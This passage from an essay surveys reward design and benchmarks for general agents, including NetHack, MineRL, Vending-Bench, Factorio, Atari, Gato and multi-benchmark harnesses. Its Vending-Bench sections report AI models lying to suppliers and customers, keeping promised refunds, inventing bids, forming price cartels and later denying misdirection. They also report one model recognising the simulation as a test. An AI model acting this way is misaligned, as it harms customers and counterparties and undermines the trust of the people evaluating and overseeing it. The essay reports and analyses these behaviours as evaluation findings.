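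Suppose the kitchen robot gets a daily score from 0 to 10 for cleanliness and another for healthy meals. It can follow one of three policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. It can clean all day and never cook, for scores of (10, 0), or cook all day and never clean, for (0, 10). It can also do some of both, but it loses time switching between them and gets (4, 4). With a weight of w on cleanliness and 1 − w on meals, the totals are

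$$\text{clean: } 10w \qquad \text{cook: } 10(1-w) \qquad \text{both: } 4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no value of w makes the third policy best. An owner who can't stand a filthy kitchen or an empty table would still choose the third policy. She might judge each policy by its worse score, which gives 0, 0 and 4.

| Policy | Scores | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse score |
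|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Cook all day | (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Do both | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin each morning | (5, 5) on average | 5 | 5 | 0 on any day, 5 for the averages |

On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two policies. If switching took less time and the third policy scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and be optimal for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

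This example is a problem for fixed weights, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each day, the designer could give the robot a reward equal to the lower of its two scores, and it would then choose to do both tasks. She could also give the reward during the day, each time the lower of the two running totals goes up. If the totals stood at 3 for cleanliness and 2 for meals, another point for cleanliness would add no reward, while another point for meals would add 1. The reward is still one number, but it now depends on what the robot did earlier.

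The robot in the last row tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to clean or cook all day. It averages (5, 5), which beats the third policy's (4, 4) on both objectives, so an owner who cares only about averages over many days has no reason to want the third policy. But the coin toss is useless to an owner who cares about every single day, because each day ends with either no healthy meal or no cleaning.

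No scalar reward can match the preferences of an owner who rates policies by the worse of the two averages. She gives the coin toss a 5 and each of the two policies it chooses between a 0. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the expected rewards of those two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

### Strict priorities

Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic orders, which rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. These orders rank outcomes by the first objective and use the second only to break ties. A designer might want a robot to rank policies by safety first and consider its other work only when two policies are equally safe.

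A large penalty for accidents comes close to this but isn't the same. Suppose a safe policy earns 5 a day, while a riskier one earns 10 but has a small daily chance of injuring someone, which carries a penalty of 1,000,000. The robot will take the risk if the chance is below about 1 in 200,000. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) assume that one outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. They show that no scalar reward can represent this preference, but a reward made of two numbers can, if the number for safety is compared first. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward on one route because the other is safer. From a different starting point, where both routes are equally dangerous, it takes the one with the higher reward.

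Many designers may not want a strict priority on safety. Almost everything a robot does in a kitchen carries some risk, and two policies will rarely be exactly equally safe, so a robot with strict priorities might stand still all day. Most people accept very small risks in return for large benefits, and a finite penalty describes that attitude better. If the designer has only a short list of policies and already knows their expected scores, a large enough penalty will also rank them in the same order as a strict priority would.

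### What can a reward express?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is easy to confuse with Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Mathematicians can study precisely whether such a reward exists for every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is instead about the abilities that appear when an agent pursues some reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. They consider three kinds of task. Alice may have a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be better than the rest. She may rank policies from better to worse, possibly leaving some unranked. Or she may rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions Bob could go through. For example, she might want him to reach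 the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

They restrict Alice to Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. They prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

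A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that walks back and forth between two rooms and presses either a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants it to press different colours in the two rooms, and doesn't mind which goes where. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is the value of its button in the left room, L, plus the value of its button in the right room, R. But

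$$(L_{\text{red}} + R_{\text{blue}}) + (L_{\text{blue}} + R_{\text{red}}) = (L_{\text{red}} + R_{\text{red}}) + (L_{\text{blue}} + R_{\text{blue}})$$

The two policies Alice wants are on the left, and the two she doesn't want are on the right. Both sides have the same total, so she can't make both policies on the left more valuable than both on the right. If she makes the two she wants equally valuable and at least as valuable as the others, the others have to be exactly as valuable too.

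Tasks that no Markov reward can express aren't extremely rare, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise report that there is none.

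They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. To choose a reward, Alice would then have to know which environment Bob will be in.

The two-room problem disappears if the reward can depend on the past. Alice could pay 1 whenever the robot presses a different colour from last time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out in general which goals need this and which have no scalar reward at all. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and start with four standard conditions:

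- Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

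John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when someone can assign every history a number, its utility, so that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. The designer can then use the change in utility after each event as a scalar reward, and over a whole run these rewards add up to the utility of the full history. The kitchen robot could receive its worse score bit by bit in this way. However, calculating the rewards may require remembering the entire run.

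For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Together, the five conditions hold exactly when utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here t is the first event, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. The first event adds a fixed amount and scales the value of what follows, but it can't change which continuation is better. Alice's buttons break this rule because pressing red in one room makes blue the right choice in the next.

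| What the designer wants | Condition it breaks | What would express it |
|---|---|---|
| Different buttons in the two rooms | temporal γ-indifference | a scalar reward that depends on the last button |
| The best worse score on each day | temporal γ-indifference | a scalar reward that depends on the day's totals |
| The best worse score after averaging | independence | no scalar reward; a rule applied to both averages |
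| Safety above everything else | continuity | two rewards, compared in order |

Reward is therefore sufficient for every reasonable goal only if all such goals meet the conditions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they do. Some people think values such as justice and mercy can't always be compared, which would violate completeness. Psychologists have also shown that human choices often violate the standard conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it. This reply is fair when the violations are mistakes, but less convincing when people would keep a preference, such as the worse-average rule, after thinking it over.

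These theorems don't refute the claim that reward is enough for intelligence, because that claim requires only that some reward in some rich world produce the right abilities. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might find that a machine releases them when the agent presses different buttons in two rooms. The agent would then learn to press the buttons in that pattern, although nobody had rewarded the pattern itself. The theorems don't support the claim either, because an agent may never learn to achieve a goal even if its designer can express that goal perfectly.

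### The agent's goal and the evaluator's score

Silver and colleagues disagree with Vamplew and colleagues about the signal an agent learns from. Evaluators choose the metric separately. Crafter, for example, has one reward but a separate score for each achievement. Conversely, evaluators could train the kitchen robot on two rewards and publish only the worse of its two scores.

The formal limits on rewards constrain evaluators much less. An evaluator who keeps the full record of a run can check whether the robot pressed different buttons in the two rooms, even if no Markov reward could have taught it to. She can rank robots by the worse of their two averages, although no scalar reward produces that ranking. If she wants safety to come first, she can compare injuries and use the other results only to break ties.

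A single score might not adequately describe an agent, even if a single reward were enough to make it intelligent. In the vending test, for example, the final balance didn't show why Claude Fable 5.2 had done poorly.

The objections to a scalar reward don't rule out a scalar score. A buyer who knows how much she values a clean kitchen relative to a good dinner can reasonably combine the two results into one number and buy the robot that scores highest. Her score doesn't change how the robots behave, so the safety objection would apply to it only if developers began training robots to raise it.

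## What happens when agents are scored by one number in one open-ended world?

Four environments used to test agents come closest to one rich world with one score: the dungeon game NetHack, the building games Minecraft and Factorio, and Andon Labs' simulated vending machine. Each requires many different skills.

### NetHack: a high score far from victory

In NetHack, the player's hero has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels, escape through five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending. If the hero dies, the player starts again in a newly generated dungeon, so nobody can win by memorising a route. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made the game available to learning agents without changing its rules.

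Medusa's island in NetHack shows how much a player has to learn. To get past it, the hero has to cross water, which rusts armour and wipes scrolls blank. Grease protects the armour and stops a kraken from dragging the hero under, but a cursed can of grease makes the hero drop any weapon. Medusa's gaze kills, so the hero should cover their eyes with a towel or hold up a mirror. Few people work all this out alone, and most rely on guides written by other players.

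Küttler and colleagues would consider the game solved once an agent ascends ten times in a row, with random characters in dungeons it has never seen. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents by their in-game score, averaged over 1,000 games. The score rises as an agent goes deeper, kills monsters, collects gold and learns about magic items. They called the score a sensible proxy but doubted that an agent trained to maximise it would win, and noted that some experts win while deliberately keeping their score low.

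*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions (games won), then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so AutoAscend won the competition on its median score without winning the game. That median was 5,300 points, only just above what players consider a beginner's score.

AutoAscend did much better with strong characters. About one in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points. A player can win the game, or "ascend", with as few as 12,200 points, though human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. These Valkyries therefore scored more than twice the minimum for a win without coming close to winning.

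Some entries raised their scores in ways that made winning less likely. They kept the hero on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. Others deliberately ended a game once the score passed a certain value, to save competition time. Hambro and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the incentive to improve results for weak characters. Improving the best games doesn't raise the median, so entrants had little reason to raise a Valkyrie's score from 30,000 points to 60,000.

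The top three entries were all symbolic, meaning people wrote their rules by hand. AutoAscend's rules for food, for example, were to eat fresh, safe corpses until full, eat stored rations when hungry, and pray when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. Its median was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. Even that entry used a trained network only for fighting, and used hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing equipment.

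The ranking therefore reflects what the programmers knew about NetHack at least as much as what their programs could learn. That is fine if the aim is to find the best NetHack player, but Chollet would give the programs little credit for knowledge that people built into them. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined what the neural agents lacked. It recorded AutoAscend's games and labeled the strategy in use at each step, so that networks could learn from the strategies as well as the key presses. Scaling up training alone was not enough to match the hand-written programs.

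*BALROG* (2024), which tests language models on several games, uses a different measure of progress in NetHack. It draws on records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level went on to ascend, and does the same for experience level, which rises as the hero defeats monsters. An agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates:

$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_{\text{dungeon level}},\; p_{\text{experience level}}\big)$$

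The BALROG measure counts the first level of each kind as 0% and ascension as 100%, and gold no longer adds anything. A plain count of levels would be harder to interpret because, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, players backtrack and enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. That paper uses the BALROG measure as its main one and also reports the raw score.

The new measure can overrate agents that descend without preparing. Humans who reach level 10 have usually prepared for it, and the estimate assumes that agents have too. An agent that runs down every staircase it finds gets the same credit, though it may die a few turns later.

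When BALROG came out, the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress over five games. The best single run reached only dungeon level 3. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Minecraft: one distant diamond

NetHack's score gives an agent some credit for almost anything useful. The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, instead set a single goal in Minecraft, a game about digging up materials and combining them. The agent starts with nothing at a random place in a newly generated world and has to obtain a diamond. To mine one, it needs an iron pickaxe, which it can make only after making wooden and stone tools and smelting iron. In the version that *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes, a run ends when the agent obtains a diamond, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes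 of play.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) calls this task rather easy for humans but hard for learning agents. Diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores, and an agent acting at random will practically never complete the whole chain. Competitors could use only 8 million samples for training, or about 111 hours of play. The time limit may also have made the task harder. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players take 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, so a typical experienced player would have run out of time.

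The organisers added rewards for the steps along the way. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the first item was worth 1 and each later item was worth twice the one before, except the diamond, which was worth four times the one before. An agent got each reward only once per run, so it couldn't raise its return by collecting wood repeatedly.

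These rewards make the task easier to learn, but they also determine how partial success counts. In a shorter chain, three items might be worth 1, 2 and 4, and a diamond 16. An agent that always collects the three items but never finds a diamond averages 7. An agent that completes the chain in a third of its runs and collects nothing in the rest averages about 7.7. The second agent ranks higher, which is sensible if only diamonds matter, but someone who needs reliable stone tools would prefer the first.

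No team obtained a diamond in 2019, according to *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to obtain one from scratch, without human examples. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts how the world responds to its actions and improves its behaviour by practising inside that model. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025.

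Collecting the diamond was a considerable achievement, since the agent had to discover a long chain of steps in worlds that changed with every run. But it is limited evidence of generality, because the diamond requires one particular chain, and an agent that has mastered it may be unable to build a shelter or grow food. Being the first to collect a diamond also shows only that the task is possible, and one success in a great many attempts would be enough to show that. DreamerV3 also did well on more than 150 other tasks with the same settings, which is better evidence. Those results support calling the learning algorithm general-purpose, but developers still have to train it on each task.

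Its successor, Dreamer 4, also tries to get the diamond, but it learns from a fixed collection of recorded play and never practises in the game. At test time it has 60 minutes, uses a mouse and keyboard, and works through the game's own crafting menus. Evaluators also give it a sequence of prompts that guides it through the steps towards the diamond, so success would be evidence that it can carry out each step, but not that it can work out which step comes next.

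Also, once agents can obtain a diamond, evaluators can only compare how often or how quickly they do it, whereas a business can always make more money.

### Vending-Bench: one average, very different runs

A vending machine's final balance has no obvious maximum, and Vending-Bench 2 has continued to separate models as they improve. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with about $8,000. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, according to Andon Labs, which estimates that a strong human strategy would make about four times as much. Backlund and Petersson suggest considering the original Vending-Bench saturated only when models understand the simulation well enough to earn a lot consistently across runs.

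Inconsistency was the larger problem in 2025. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an average net worth of $572 over five runs, slightly more than its opening $500. That average doesn't represent either the four runs that failed within days without selling anything or the one that went well. No run ended below $476, so the successful one ended with at most about $955.

Many runs failed because of one small mistake. On the morning of a delivery date that a supplier had emailed, the model would assume that the goods had already arrived. They often came later in the day, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. A person would probably have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided instead that the business had collapsed, announced its closure and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its best run, it tracked its bestsellers and noticed that it sold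 more at weekends.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models stopped selling because their memory filled up. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Across the models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Backlund and Petersson found the misread deliveries by reading the transcripts.

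The strongest models now seem to avoid such breakdowns. Andon Labs observes that the leaders on version 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap supplies by bargaining or switching suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was much worse at this. It paid $2.40 for cans of soda and once sent money to a supplier that had gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Among the leaders, the benchmark may now mostly test buying skill, although its designers meant it to test coherence.

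Small differences in the ranking are still not reliable evidence that one model is better than another. On the leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap is far too small to establish which is better, whether the ± margins are standard deviations (the spread between runs) or standard errors (the uncertainty of the average). The distinction matters more for GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5, which is about four times its own standard error if the margins are standard deviations, but less than twice if they are standard errors.

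### Profit from lies and price fixing

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the model that its final bank balance is all that counts. Some models have pursued a higher balance at the expense of customers, suppliers and rivals.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water at $3. Futurism adds that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

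Later models tried more elaborate schemes. In a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. The agreement alone would have helped all three models at the customers' expense, without any of them managing its business better.

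| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for; no price fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented suppliers' bids, ignored refunds; proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds; no price fixing |
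| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds; rejected price fixing about thirty times |

These reports come from Andon Labs, except those about Opus 5's invented bids and ignored refunds, which come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Nobody has measured how much of each balance came from misconduct, but the share could be substantial. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. If the machine sold ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to almost $1,300 over the year. Honest bargaining might have won part of that discount, so the lie may have been worth less.

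It is also unclear whether honest agents earn less overall. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this model took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Astra then took first place without lying. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle the question. A better experiment would run the same model many times with and without an explicit rule against deception.

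TechRepublic rightly notes that a model's behaviour in a simulation doesn't prove it would do the same in a live business. A model that recognises the shop as a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, may treat the suppliers as characters in a game. If it does, the lies are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, but the balance is still no better as a measure of management.

### Few runs and early mistakes

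A simulated year produces thousands of messages but only one independent result, because what happens on day 200 depends on everything before it. The standard error of an average over n runs is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation between runs. The NetHack competition evaluated its finalists on 4,096 games over a day, so its organisers could divide the spread in scores by 64. Vending-Bench's five runs allow a division by only 2.2. For the same spread, the average is therefore about 29 times less precise.

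More runs would make the average more reliable, but halving its error takes four times as many, which evaluators can more easily afford for a cheap model. A one-year run in the shop costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Going from six runs to 24 would therefore bring the total to about $19,400 for Astra and $2,500 for Sol.

Long runs also magnify small differences in reliability. If a model has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake from which it never recovers, it has only a 2.6% chance of getting through 365 days. With a daily risk of 0.1%, the chance is 69%. This is a good reason to use long tests, since an owner wants the model to work all year and a one-day test would rarely reveal the difference.

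The disadvantage is that an agent that fails early is never tested on what comes later. A model that gives up on day 18 doesn't have to handle a supplier's bankruptcy in the autumn, and a NetHack agent that starves on the third level never faces Medusa. A rich world may contain hundreds of challenges, but an agent's score depends only on the ones it reaches, so a weak agent's score depends mostly on a few early skills.

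Newer business simulations include measurements meant to recover some of the missing information. *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and lists several additions researchers have made: records of intermediate progress, separate scores for different parts of the business, and ways to trace gains and losses to particular actions. These help explain what happened in the part of the world the agent reached, but an evaluator has to start the agent somewhere else to learn about the rest.

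### Factorio: one world, scored in two ways

*Factorio Learning Environment* (2025) scores agents by one number in Factorio, an open-ended game about building automated factories. Players mine and smelt ore, then connect drills, conveyor belts and assembling machines that keep producing on their own. Language models play by writing short programs that place and connect the machines, and by reading the output and error messages.

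In lab-play, the agent gets a fixed supply of materials and a specific task, such as building a production line for a certain item. In open-play, it starts on a newly generated map and has to build the largest factory it can. The open-play score is based on the value of what the factory produces, and items that are more complex to make are worth more.

This score can keep rising as long as the factory grows, but very different factories can earn the same total. Suppose an iron plate is worth 1 point and an electronic circuit 10. An agent that uses many simple furnaces to make 1,000 plates a minute earns as much as one that makes 100 circuits a minute, but only the second has learned to combine several materials in the right proportions. A record of which items each agent has produced would show the difference.

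The models of early 2025 struggled in both settings, partly because of weak spatial reasoning. In lab-play, they showed promising skills over short stretches but often failed to get a production line working under the constraints, apparently because they were poor at analysing their own errors. In open-play, they found ways to speed up growth, such as switching to electric drills, but couldn't automate complex products such as electronic circuits.

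Open-play showed whether a model would invest in better equipment without being asked. Lab-play can't test this if the agent receives the equipment and the goal at the start. But an agent that never makes circuits in open-play may be unable to build the production line, may have run out of time, or may have chosen to expand its iron production instead. An evaluator can check whether it is able to build the line by giving it the materials in lab-play and asking for circuits. If it succeeds, something other than inability kept it from making circuits in open-play. If it keeps failing, it probably can't build the line.

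## How do suites of separate tasks test for generality?

Factorio's lab-play starts an agent at a chosen problem, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for it to get that far in the game. A multi-task suite does the same with many separate environments. The agent starts afresh in each one, so failing one task doesn't keep it from attempting the rest. A good result can mean very different things, depending on whether one agent did all the tasks or developers trained a new agent for each.

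### Atari: one algorithm, dozens of agents

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013) turned Atari 2600 games into a suite. Every game runs on the same emulator, shows the agent the same kind of screen and accepts the same 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button), so researchers could run one algorithm on any game without rewriting it. The designers tuned their own algorithms on five games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles.

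*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) made the suite famous. Its deep Q-network, or DQN, learns from the screen and the score to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for 49 games, but trained a new network from scratch on each. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the games, but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

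This is good evidence that the learning algorithm is general-purpose, but none of the 49 trained networks was.

Training so many agents also takes a lot of computation. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, put the full Atari protocol at more than 2,000 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. With 57 games and five runs of each, that is about a week per run on one processor. Few university groups can repeat such an experiment every time they change an algorithm.

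### Agent57 and the hardest games

Montezuma's Revenge was one of a few games that learning agents could not play well for years. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key. Skiing is hard because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, when it is hard to tell which of the agent's many moves caused it.

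Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The agent gets a large bonus for reaching a situation unlike those earlier in the same game, and a larger one if such situations have been rare throughout training. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge can therefore learn from reaching a new ladder, long before it scores any points.

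Agent57 learns a family of 32 policies for each game, with different values of β and of the discount factor γ. A higher β makes a policy explore more, and a policy with β at zero only pursues points. A high γ gives more weight to distant rewards, which Skiing requires. A penalty 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight if γ is 0.9999, but less than 0.01% if γ is 0.99. Another component tracks which policies have recently earned the most points and uses those more often, so nobody has to choose the balance for each game by hand.

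Beating the baseline on every game is harder than getting a high average, which a few huge scores can produce. But Badia and colleagues knew which games earlier agents had failed at and designed these parts to handle those games. Success on all 57 games is therefore weaker evidence that the agent would succeed on a 58th than it would be if the suite had been new to the researchers.

Agent57 also needed far more practice than any person gets. According to *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2022), it took nearly 80 billion frames to pass the baseline in every game, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The paper's own agent passed the baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

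### Memorised moves and generated levels

An Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses from the same starting point always produce the same game. An agent could in principle score well by replaying a fixed sequence of moves while ignoring the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program that ignores the screen and searches for sequences of actions to memorise. It scored respectably in the deterministic games, but its scores fell sharply when the researchers introduced "sticky actions", which gave the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delays.

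Sticky actions don't change the game itself. The ladders in Montezuma's Revenge are always in the same places, so an agent can still learn that layout thoroughly without learning anything about layouts in general. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with Procgen, a suite of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents train on a limited set of levels and are then tested on new ones. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

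An agent that has practised on a few hundred levels of a game can look much more capable than it is. Procgen exposes this by testing whether the agent's skill carries over to new levels of the same game. It doesn't test whether skill carries over to different games, because the rules stay the same and developers train a separate agent for each of the 16 games.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

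*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that used the same 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and learned to predict the next item in it. For most control tasks, it learned from recordings of specialist agents already trained with other algorithms.

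Gato reached at least half of the expert's score in more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, compared with 57 for Agent57. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design on Atari alone, it beat the human score in 44 games, so the broader training reduced Gato's performance on Atari.

Gato is general in a sense that Agent57 isn't, because a single trained agent performed all of its tasks. But it had learned those tasks from recordings of them. Reed and colleagues also held out four tasks and tested how quickly the network could learn each one from a few demonstrations. Its earlier training helped with some of them but gave no advantage in the Atari game Boxing. The number of tasks an agent has learned is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will learn a new one.

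### Connecting one agent to many benchmarks

Atari games all have a screen and a joystick, but benchmarks for language-model agents have no common interface. The ICLR blog post *Ready For General Agents?* describes how this hinders tests of generality. In Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service, the agent either writes to the customer or uses a tool on each turn. In WebArena it clicks and scrolls, and in TerminalBench it types commands. SWE-Bench provides bugs in real software for the agent to fix, but no standard instructions for how to fix them or submit the result.

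Researchers have to fill these gaps themselves, and each group does so a little differently. Some projects run many benchmarks but attach a different agent to each. Others make all agents use one interface, such as a command line, which puts agents designed for a different one at a disadvantage. In both cases, a low score may result from how the agent was connected to the task.

The same post gives some evidence that agents may not need much tailoring. SWE-Agent, a specialised program of about 4,200 lines, solved 67% of the tasks in SWE-Bench at roughly $2.50 each. Mini SWE-Agent, which has only 131 lines of general-purpose code, solved 65% at $0.37 each with the same language model. This comparison covers only one benchmark and one model, and it doesn't show that the smaller program could also handle a different kind of task, such as a customer's complaint.

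*General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests that directly. The researchers wrote a protocol that describes every benchmark in terms of a task, a context (what the agent should know) and the actions the agent may take. Each agent can then work in its usual way, whether by calling tools, writing code or typing commands. The researchers tested all 150 combinations of five agent architectures (the harnesses around a model), five models and six benchmarks.

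Two of the architectures are Claude Code and OpenAI Solo, which use software from Anthropic and OpenAI. Smolagent acts by writing Python code. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and the fifth architecture adds a step that first narrows the list of tools. The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two with openly available weights, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. These five systems ranked highest on the Open Agent Leaderboard, where the team publishes its results. The last column shows the average cost per task divided by the success rate.

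| Architecture | Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| ReAct with shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| ReAct with shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

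Switching the architecture changed a model's results by up to 12 percentage points. Opus 4.5 did best in a rival company's harness, so a developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Shortlisting the available tools improved every model's results and made some combinations work that otherwise failed.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. On average, the two open-weight models scored 18 to 29 points below the leading closed ones. The size of the model's effect must depend partly on which models were tested, since Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 62% in the same harness. A buyer choosing between those two might gain more from a better harness, or from Gemini's much lower price.

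Bandel and colleagues found that their agents adapted to every domain without customisation. According to the leaderboard, the best general agent matched or beat the best specialised system on most of the benchmarks. The specialised scores came from each benchmark's own leaderboard, so the two sides may have used different models. The benchmarks were "unfamiliar" only in the sense that nobody had adapted the agents to them. They were already established, so the models may well have encountered similar or even identical tasks in training.

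The open-weight models, unlike the closed ones, had what Bandel and colleagues call "generality sinks", which are particular architectures or benchmarks on which a model consistently collapses. An average can hide this, because a model that solves 60% of the tasks in all six benchmarks has the same average as one that solves 72% in five and none in the sixth. Only the first is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which jobs will come up. The architectures also had characteristic failures that can't be seen in the overall scores. Failed runs cost 20–54% more than successful ones, so giving up early on a hopeless task can save a good deal of money.

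### A separate score for each ability

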